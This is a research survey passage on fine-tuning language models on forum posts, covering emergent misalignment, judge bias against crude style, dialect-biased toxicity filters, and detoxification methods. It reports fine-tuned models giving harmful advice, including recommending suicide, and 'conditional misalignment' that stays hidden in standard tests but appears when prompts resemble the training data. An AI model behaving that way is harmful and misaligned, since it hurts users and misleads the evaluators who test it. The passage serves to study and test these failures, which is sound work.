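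This experiment is the closest to training on forum text, and its results are fairly reassuring. Some models had moderate to high misalignment scores after only five to ten training steps, but they had also become incoherent. Among models that stayed mostly coherent, less than 1% of answers were misaligned for every dataset. Models trained on flawed data did only slightly and inconsistently worse than those trained on good data, and the toxic persona feature stayed largely inactive.

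Misalignment can be hard to distinguish from forum humor. A model tuned on ordinary Python functions told a user with a trespassing neighbor to put up a sign and, if that failed, to urinate on the lawn every morning "to assert dominance". The grader labeled this answer misaligned, but it would pass as an ordinary joke on many forums.

The unfamiliar style of human writing may have caused the incoherence. When GPT-4o made small changes to the wording of four of the datasets, models trained on the reworded versions were less incoherent and less misaligned. Forum slang is presumably even further from an assistant's usual style than the answers in these datasets.

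The one exception among coherent models was a version of GPT-4o trained to answer every request, which Wang and colleagues tested. Before fine-tuning on harmless human data, 7% of its answers were misaligned, and about half of those recommended suicide to people who had asked for help with ordinary problems. The fine-tuning raised its misalignment score to as much as three times the original level, but the bad answers were mostly of the same kinds.

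None of these datasets was a collection of hostile posts, and Wang and colleagues say that more clearly malicious human data might still cause emergent misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) investigates this by searching ordinary web pages for those that most activate persona features. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) summarizes related research by Vetter and colleagues, who found that whether such text causes misalignment seems to depend on whether it has the form of a request and an answer, or wording typical of a language model. Raw forum posts usually have neither, though a developer who converts threads into question-and-answer pairs would give them the request-and-answer form.

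### Swearing without malice

Fine-tuning can also change a model's manner without changing the advice it learned from its training data. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a post by megasilverfist (2025) on the discussion site LessWrong, describes an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. The model wrote answers about Wikipedia topics, and another model added frequent swearing without changing the facts. Two models then screened the results for hostility and other problems, which left about 2,000 examples. The author trained a control model on the polite originals.

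The tuned model swore, was blunt with users and became somewhat less coherent. It also gave some opinions that were unusual for an assistant. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it often proposed far-left policies such as a global minimum wage or extreme redistribution of wealth, generally because they would help people.

The language model that judged the answers didn't reliably separate manner from values. It gave 10 points out of 100 for alignment to an enthusiastic, foul-mouthed description of a seed vault in Norway. The author switched to another judge and instructed it to ignore profanity, which reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. The new judge gave zero both to a crude offer to help a bored user and to an answer containing a request for help tracking down a woman who had left.

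The author then read the 75 worst-scoring answers and judged only 10 clearly malicious, two selfish, and the other 63 (84%) neither. The control model gave no malicious answers, so the swearing does seem to have caused some real harm. These numbers are rough because the author knew which model had written the answers, and relatives checked only 10 of the ratings.

A judge biased against crude language can report a large effect where none exists. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of harmless polite answers and 25% of harmless crude ones. If a forum model is crude in 80% of its answers and never harmful, the judge will flag about 20% of its answers, the same rate as in the insecure-code experiment.

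megasilverfist concluded that the answers, including the harmful ones, fit the kind of person who swears a lot, while insecure code produces something closer to a cartoon villain. This fits the persona explanation, but it suggests that different training data can bring out different characters. Crude language may also be more than a surface feature, because a model that has learned to swear may also pick up other habits of people who swear. Bostock (2025), in *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, ran a similar test with answers about excrement, which later researchers list among the harmless datasets that can cause the effect.

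### Popular tweets and skipped reasoning

Xing and colleagues found that training on tweets made models more willing to follow harmful instructions. They also tested the models' reasoning and personality, and called the combined decline "brain rot". The table shows scores out of 100 for Llama 3 8B. The popular tweets had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, replies and shares, while the unpopular ones had more than 100 tokens and no likes, replies or shares.

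| Test | Before tweets | Long, unpopular tweets | Short, popular tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, with step-by-step reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Using information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 |

Much of the decline in reasoning came from a new habit of skipping straight to the answer. After training on short, popular tweets, the model gave no reasoning for 84% of the science questions it got wrong. A model tuned on 30-token forum replies could easily learn the same habit. Six rounds of feedback from a stronger model brought the skipping close to its original level, but the model's own feedback led to more errors.

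Both the popularity and the shortness of the tweets lowered the science score. When the researchers selected tweets only by popularity, training on the popular ones gave a score 16.6 points lower than training on the unpopular ones. When they selected only by length, the gap was 10 points. For harmful instructions, length mattered much more than popularity. After further training on 50,000 general instructions, the science score was still about 17 points below the original.

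Training on low-quality tweets, such as clickbait and conspiracy theories, harmed reasoning less than training on short, popular ones. The science score was 67.7 after training on low-quality tweets and 76.6 after training on high-quality ones. Replacing a fifth of the low-quality tweets with high-quality ones eliminated the gap.

The evidence that the model's values changed is weaker. The personality test was multiple-choice, so a judge couldn't have mistaken crude wording for bad character. But the scores moved erratically. The psychopathy score was 25.8 after training only on high-quality tweets, 9.3 when 80% of the tweets were low-quality, and 46.1 when all of them were. A steady change in values would have produced a more regular pattern.

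### What a single misalignment rate hides

Most studies of emergent misalignment report one number, the share of answers that a judge considers misaligned. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) instead scored eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination, abusive content and dangerous content. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data.

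Each score is the increase in a model's rate of bad behavior divided by the largest increase possible. If a model was deceptive in 60% of its answers before fine-tuning and 70% afterward, the rate rose by 10 points out of a possible 40, for a score of 0.25.

The standard eight questions showed reasonably well how much behavior had changed overall, but not which behaviors had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. Two datasets had average rates of zero on the questions, yet one, insecure code, had raised discrimination by 0.18, and the other, a set of math answers, had raised deception by 0.31. A developer who asked a forum model only the standard questions could miss changes like these.

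Abusive content from a forum model should be assessed separately, because the model learns it directly from the training data. Domingues and colleagues report such behaviors separately and don't count them as emergent. By that standard, more insults from a model tuned on /pol/ wouldn't be emergent misalignment, but more false medical claims could be.

Lost ability can also be mistaken for misalignment. The test for hallucination compares answers with known facts, so a model that has lost factual knowledge can get the same score as one that has become more prone to making things up. Ministral 3 14B, which had the largest average change in behavior (0.565), also lost 6.7 points on tests of knowledge, math and following instructions. Domingues and colleagues warn that some of its apparent misalignment may be lost ability. But Gemma 3 4B lost almost as much, 5.9 points, and its behavior changed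 much less (0.217), so lost ability can't be the whole explanation.

Other models misbehave while remaining coherent. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports small models that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time. Broken models therefore can't account for all emergent misalignment, though they may account for some of the results on human-written data.

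### Misbehavior that appears only in familiar contexts

A model fine-tuned on a forum's posts could also pass ordinary tests but misbehave when a prompt resembles those posts. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when they changed a prompt so that the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned.

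Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a similar effect. GPT-4o trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when it was prompted to format its answers like code, the rate was 25%, and it was 22% even when only 20% of the data was insecure code.

Forum models are often trained on mixed data too. Chu and colleagues, for instance, added general examples to their communities' tweets. Such examples could make a model look safe in an ordinary chat without changing how it answers in a thread.

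Later training on good data worked better. After 10,000 helpful conversations, a model previously tuned on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, though 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned with the code format. The quick repair that Wang and colleagues reported may have left similar traces of misalignment. The control data, in which users asked for insecure code for teaching, also caused more misalignment than it had appeared to. GPT-4.1 models trained on that data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class.

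Researchers should therefore test a forum model by asking the same questions in at least three formats: an ordinary chat, a post on that forum, and a post on an unrelated forum. The third format shows whether any forum thread causes the problem or only those that resemble the training data. Likely triggers include the forum's slang, reply markers and common topics.

A model that gives bad answers in the forum's format may be copying members accurately, so these answers aren't necessarily a sign of emergent misalignment. But if 10% of members' replies to health questions contain dangerous advice and 30% of the model's do, or if the model gives such advice on subjects where members don't, it is doing more than copying them.

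### Bad intent or bad manners

A high misalignment score for a forum model has two possible explanations. Hostile posts may have taught the model to act like someone with bad intentions in every context, or the judge may have scored the forum's crude style as bad values.

The insecure-code experiment favors the first reading, because flawed code contains no crude language. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) also found in *Alignment Pretraining* that content can matter when style can't affect the score. They trained models from scratch and tested them on multiple-choice questions about how an AI should act. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs, which made up roughly 1% of the training data, reduced harmful choices from 45% to 9%. Documents about badly behaved AIs raised harmful choices only to 51%, and had no effect on questions drawn from other sources.

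The profanity experiment favors the second reading, since most of the answers with the worst scores were merely rude. The results on human-written data suggest that real posts may be less likely to cause emergent misalignment than artificial examples of bad behavior. So if a model tuned on raw forum posts got a high score, much of that score would probably reflect style or incoherence. But posts that encourage violence or mock victims express bad intentions much more clearly than anything in those human-written datasets, so the first reading could still be right for the worst forums.

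An experiment could separate the two by varying content and style independently. A researcher would prepare four versions of a forum dataset, matched for topic and length:

| | Forum's crude style | Polite style |
|---|---|---|
| **Hostile content** | Threats and contempt in the forum's slang | The same threats and contempt, politely worded |
| **Harmless content** | Friendly or factual posts full of swearing | The same posts, politely worded |

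A language model should rewrite all four, so that machine-written wording doesn't give one version an advantage. A fifth model, tuned on the original posts, would show whether rewriting had changed the result. The researcher would fine-tune several copies on each version and ask every copy the same unrelated questions, in a chat and in the forum's format. Tests of reasoning and coherence would show whether any model had become less capable.

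Another model would then restate every answer in neutral language without changing its advice. People would check a sample of the restatements for accuracy, and raters who didn't know which model an answer came from would score both versions. A useful addition, proposed in *megasilverfist's shortform*, is to fine-tune a model on answers in African American English. If the judge scores those answers lower for the same advice, it is penalizing the dialect.

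If bad intent generalizes, the model trained on polite hostility should give harmful answers to unrelated questions. If the judge's scoring is wrong, the model trained on harmless swearing should get bad scores for its original answers but normal scores once those answers are restated. If the restated answers are still harmful, training on the crude style itself has changed how the model behaves.

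## Cleaning the corpus versus keeping the community's voice

A developer can remove a forum's worst posts before training a model on the rest. The model will probably be less abusive, but it will imitate the community as if its members had never written the deleted posts. If the developer's filter also misclassifies some members' ordinary speech as abuse, the model will underrepresent those members.

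### Removing repeats and capping authors

Deduplication and author caps remove posts without regard to their meaning. Removing repeats lowers the toxic share if the most repeated texts are toxic, but raises it if they are harmless. Suppose 1,000 of a forum's 10,000 posts say only "bump" and 1,200 others are toxic, with no repeats among them. Keeping a single "bump" raises the toxic share from 12% to 13.3%. Deduplication most reduces the presence of members who take part mainly by repeating the forum's stock phrases.

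Capping the number of posts per author removes posts only from prolific members, so it lowers the share of toxic posts only if those members' posts are toxic more often than everyone else's.

### What a toxicity cutoff removes

A toxicity cutoff deletes every post that scores above a chosen value. Suppose a forum has 10,000 posts, 2,000 of them in a dialect that some members share. Human readers would call 15% of the dialect posts and 15% of the others toxic. The developer's classifier catches 80% of the toxic posts in each group, but it also often flags harmless dialect posts as toxic. As a result, the cutoff removes 45% of the dialect posts, compared with 25% of all posts.

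| | Dialect | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts before filtering | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Toxic posts removed | 240 of 300 | 960 of 1,200 |
| Harmless posts removed | 660 of 1,700 | 640 of 6,800 |
| Posts left | 1,100 | 6,400 |

Filtering lowers the toxic share from 15% to 4%, so a model that learned the filtered archive perfectly would have a toxicity amplification ratio of 0.27. But more than half of the deleted posts were harmless, and about half of those harmless posts were in the dialect, compared with only a fifth of all posts on the forum.

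The dialect's share of the archive falls from 20% to 14.7%, so the model would use it 0.73 times as often as the members do. This ratio is the share of dialect posts kept (55%) divided by the share of all posts kept (75%).

Rewriting toxic posts is an alternative to deleting them. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) rewrites a collection of hate speech and fine-tunes small Qwen models on the result. Rewriting can keep a post's subject and its place in a thread, but the model then learns from sentences that no member wrote.

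### Early evidence on whose speech filters remove

One real filter removed minority dialects even more unevenly than the one in the example. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a collection of web pages widely used to train language models. C4's creators had deleted every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. This removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in white-aligned English, according to a dialect classifier. The list removed about 7.6% of pages overall, so African American English's share of the collection fell by more than a third.

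Only about 31% of the deleted pages were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. In a small sample of deleted pages, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" weren't offensive or sexual.

Welbl and colleagues trained models on versions of C4 filtered further by Perspective toxicity score. Cutoffs of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 removed 15%, 43% and 78% of the documents. With the strictest cutoff, the chance that a model produced at least one toxic text in 25 unprompted samples fell from 16% to 4%. The model's loss rose by 34% on the most toxic test documents and by 7% on the least toxic.

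The loss also rose more for text about female actors than for text about male actors, and more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. Before filtering, the model predicted text about male and female actors almost equally well.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. One was further training on nontoxic comments, and the other three changed or filtered the output during generation. On harmless tweets, one of those three multiplied the model's perplexity by 2.1 for tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 for tweets that mentioned minority groups.

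They also compared tweets in African American English with white-aligned versions of the same tweets. The model's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English versions before detoxification, and about 400 times as high at the strongest setting of another steering method. Human raters found that detoxified models also wrote worse continuations of the African American English tweets and strayed from the topic more often.

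The detoxification methods were trained on comments from news sites, so some of the damage could come from testing them on tweets. That mismatch doesn't easily explain why the damage differs between two versions of the same tweet. Xu and colleagues blame the training labels, which too often mark harmless dialect and mentions of minorities as toxic.

### Newer filters

More recent filters still tend to remove minority speech. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, ran 16 automated filters on web pages and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American English than white mainstream English.

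Their study also casts some doubt on the earlier C4 figure. Native speakers of African American English checked pages that the dialect classifier had assigned to it. They found features of the dialect in only 45% of pages with a classifier probability of 50% to 60%, and in 23% of pages with a probability above 90%. Many of the pages without these features were lists of search terms and artists' names. Dodge and colleagues used the same classifier, so their 42% probably includes many pages not written in the dialect.

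The native speakers judged that the word list had also worked partly as intended, removing many texts that stereotyped speakers of the dialect or were inappropriate for a model to generate. But they considered 28.9% of the remaining texts inappropriate too.

A quality filter can even increase the share of harmful text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) tested seven filtering methods on web text that mentioned named people. One method kept pages similar to those that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. It kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that other filters had marked as harmful, so the harmful share rose by about a quarter.

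The filters aimed at harmful content removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. C4's word list, for example, removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Part of the gap came from mentions of pornographic actors, which a filter for sexual content might be meant to remove.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. Among these, C4's word list flagged 77% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged text in a sample of 500 sentences. That figure may overstate how often filters are wrong, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

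All four filters also missed 2,948 sentences that one of the study's safety classifiers identified as containing toxic or demeaning content. A developer who relies on such filters may therefore remove harmless posts and still train on hostile ones.

All these studies examined general web text or tweets. The bias probably affects forum archives too, since developers use similar classifiers on them, but the size of the loss would depend on the forum's slang.

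### Labeling toxic posts

A developer can keep toxic posts in the training data and put a label such as "toxic" or "not toxic" before every post. The model then learns to predict each label from the thread, and each post from the thread and the label. If it learns accurately and generates its own labels, it will write toxic posts as often as the community does. If the developer always supplies "not toxic", the model will write roughly as if the toxic posts had been deleted before training.

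Labels don't correct a biased classifier. In the earlier example, a model restricted to writing "not toxic" posts would still use the dialect only 14.7% of the time, rather than 20%. But the original posts remain in the training data, so the developer can remove the restriction without retraining.

The closest test on forum text used instructions rather than a label for each post. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen base model on 24,000 posts and replies from Change My View, a subreddit where people invite others to argue against their opinions. They chose replies that were both persuasive and toxic. Each training prompt asked for a mean or harassing reply, but the test prompts didn't.

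The idea is that the model learns to be mean when asked rather than in general. Four of the five training instructions tested led to less harassment than ordinary training followed by a request to be nice. Stronger wording, such as asking for a "very mean and disrespectful" reply, worked better than milder wording. An instruction to write something that would trigger a moderation system didn't work.

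The method has drawbacks for a forum model. The trained model became worse at following instructions, and early experiments suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. When asked to be mean, the model was also less harassing than one trained without the method, so a researcher who planned to restore the community's hostility might get too little of it.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) applies a similar idea to hazardous biological knowledge. It puts a special marker before dangerous answers during training, trains the model to refuse the same questions when the marker is absent, and leaves the marker out when people use the model. Training on refusals suits dangerous instructions better than forum posts, since forum members rarely answer each other with refusals.

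Another approach is to let the model read toxic posts without learning to write them. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) kept risky text in the context but didn't train the model to produce it. Their models became better at recognizing toxic content without writing more of it. On a forum, this method would preserve members' objections to abuse along with the comments they were answering. It was a pretraining experiment, though, and a fine-tuned model might still write abuse it had learned in pretraining.

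### Filtering and steering the output

A developer can also filter the model's output without changing the archive or the trained model. Welbl and colleagues had a model write up to four continuations of each prompt and return the first with a very low toxicity score, or the lowest-scoring one if none qualified. With harmless prompts, the chance of at least one toxic result in 25 attempts fell from 44% to 5%.

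Output filters can suppress a dialect while barely raising the loss per token, the standard measure of model quality. Welbl and colleagues showed that if a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can't raise this loss by more than −ln(ε) ÷ n, where n is the number of tokens in the text. Suppose a filter accepts each post in a dialect with a probability of 0.25 and accepts all other posts. For 30-token posts, the loss rises by at most 0.046 per token, but a dialect that made up 20% of the model's posts before filtering would make up about 6% afterward.

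Steering changes the model's internal activity as it generates text, and newer methods can do this without additional training. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026), for example, adjusts the numbers that represent the input.

Because steering is adjustable, it could also help a model match a community. If a forum model writes toxic posts at 1.5 times the members' rate, a researcher could steer it just enough to lower its rate to theirs, but would still have to check that the remaining toxic posts appeared in the right threads.

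### Adding 4chan text to make a model easier to steer

Removing toxic text from the training data may make steering harder. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from scratch. They gave every version the same amount of text from C4 and added text from the /pol/ archive that Kilcher had used, in shares from 0% to 25%. They trained each version twice.

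Steering the models involved finding attention heads (parts of the model that combine information from different tokens) whose activity best distinguished toxic from harmless text, then shifting the activity of 30 heads away from the toxic direction during generation. The table gives average toxicity scores out of 100 on two sets of prompts, and the model's loss on ordinary web text.

| 4chan share | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
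|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 0% | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, more 4chan text generally made the model more toxic, up to a share of 20%. With steering, toxicity fell as the share rose to 10%, then increased again, though it stayed below that of the model trained only on C4.

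Comparing the two models at the same steering strength exaggerates the benefit, because strong steering damaged the 10% model more. It is fairer to compare weak steering of the 10% model with medium steering of the clean one. In that comparison, the 10% model was much less toxic on ToxiGen, about equally toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, and had a lower loss. A simple request to be respectful also worked better on the 10% model, lowering its RealToxicityPrompts score from 46.1 to 24.8 while barely changing the clean model's score.

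Li and colleagues also tested two labeling methods developed by Prabhumoye and colleagues, which add a toxicity score or a sentence about toxicity to the pretraining text. These lowered the ToxiGen score to between 19 and 22 but left the RealToxicityPrompts score at 28 to 30.

Their explanation is that a model represents concepts as directions in its internal activity. It has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept i as:

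entanglement = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

Here v is a direction of length 1. The result is 0 if a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the one for, say, medical language, steering away from toxicity also disrupts medical language. A concept that is rare in the training data may share its direction with others, and more examples could give it a clearer direction of its own.

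They tested this in a tiny model that had to fit 12 artificial features into four dimensions. As they added examples of the underrepresented features, the entanglement of those features fell toward the level of the others, about 0.8. Their test in Olmo-1B was less direct. They measured how accurately simple classifiers could detect toxicity from each attention head. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher with 25% 4chan text than with none, and more heads were especially accurate. This result fits their explanation but doesn't measure how much the direction for toxicity overlapped with others.

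The experiment has other limits. It used one small model and changed its pretraining, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning an existing model on a forum's posts would make the model easier to steer. It also had no control with added harmless forum posts, so some of the benefit could have come from more informal text rather than from toxicity. The best share of 4chan text varies, and Li and colleagues recommend finding it by experiment. They treated 4chan as almost completely toxic, but only 37% of /pol/ posts score above the midpoint on Perspective's toxicity scale, so training data with a 10% share of 4chan text may have been only about 4% toxic.

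For a forum model, minimizing toxicity is also a different goal from maximizing accuracy. A model meant to represent /pol/ would greatly understate the forum's toxicity if it scored 2.6.

### Safety training after the forum's posts

Later safety training can make a forum model more polite, but it replaces some of what the model learned from members with what raters prefer. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a form of preference tuning reduced the 10% model's RealToxicityPrompts score from 46.1 to 13.0, but the clean model's score only from 31.2 to 29.7.

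Training on polite text doesn't necessarily erase the abuse a model has learned. Gehman and colleagues found that certain prompts could still make GPT-2 produce toxic text after further training on nontoxic text. They suggested that the model might have memorized some toxic examples, or that such examples might be harder to unlearn. Xu and colleagues tested this kind of training along with three other methods and found that it can also remove minority speech.

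### Who should decide

Researchers who study a community have good reason to leave its archive intact. If a developer removes the misogyny from r/Incels posts, a model trained on them can't show how often members express it. Machine-written abuse is a poor substitute, since the human-written dataset that Pletenev and colleagues examined contained 390 different insults, more than any of the machine-written datasets. But anyone who obtains a faithful model of a hostile forum can use it to produce as much abuse as they want. Restricting access reduces that risk but makes the research harder for others to check.

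People who use a public chatbot see individual replies, and knowing that the forum's members are just as rude doesn't help someone the chatbot insults. Welbl and colleagues argue that a model shouldn't use slurs that a group has reclaimed, even if members of the group can do so safely, because the model has no identity. They acknowledge that this policy would be wrong for some applications.

Detoxification can also harm the people it is meant to protect. Xu and colleagues warn that speakers of a minority dialect may have to change how they write to get good answers. They cite Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

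A third view is that the community should have a say in how a model represents it. Deas and colleagues recommend involving speakers of African American English in choosing and filtering data, and Stranisci and colleagues want affected groups to have more control over data about them. A group's preferences may surprise outsiders. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that wrote mainstream English. Many speakers may want a model to understand their dialect without imitating it.

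Consultation won't always produce a clear answer. The native speakers in Deas and colleagues' study showed little agreement on which texts were appropriate for a model to generate. Members of r/Incels and the women they wrote about would probably want different things. Users of /pol/ are anonymous, so a developer couldn't easily tell who belonged to the community.

### Matching the method to the purpose

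For research on what a forum's members write, the best choice is usually to keep every post, label the toxic ones, and sample at a temperature of 1 without steering. Limiting the number of posts per author makes sense if the question is about typical members rather than typical posts. Removing repeated posts makes sense only if the researcher wants to study original writing, because slogans are part of how many communities talk. Only approved researchers should have access to a hostile model trained this way.

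A public chatbot needs stronger controls, but deleting every post above a cutoff is a crude way to get them. Labels, an output filter and later safety training leave more of the community's knowledge in the model, and the developer can adjust the filter after users complain. It still makes sense to delete some material, such as private addresses and threats against named people. A hate speech detector needs to recognize abuse but not write it, so training it to read toxic posts without reproducing them is a better fit.

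If a community wants a model for its own use, members should help choose the labels and review samples of the output. People the posts often target should have a say too, especially if outsiders will use the model.

A developer who uses a cutoff should publish how many posts it removed from each dialect or group, and ask people who know the dialect to read a random sample of the deleted posts. In the earlier example, a sample of 300 deleted posts would include about 108 in the dialect, and readers would find about 79 of those harmless. The developer could then raise the cutoff or restore those posts before training.
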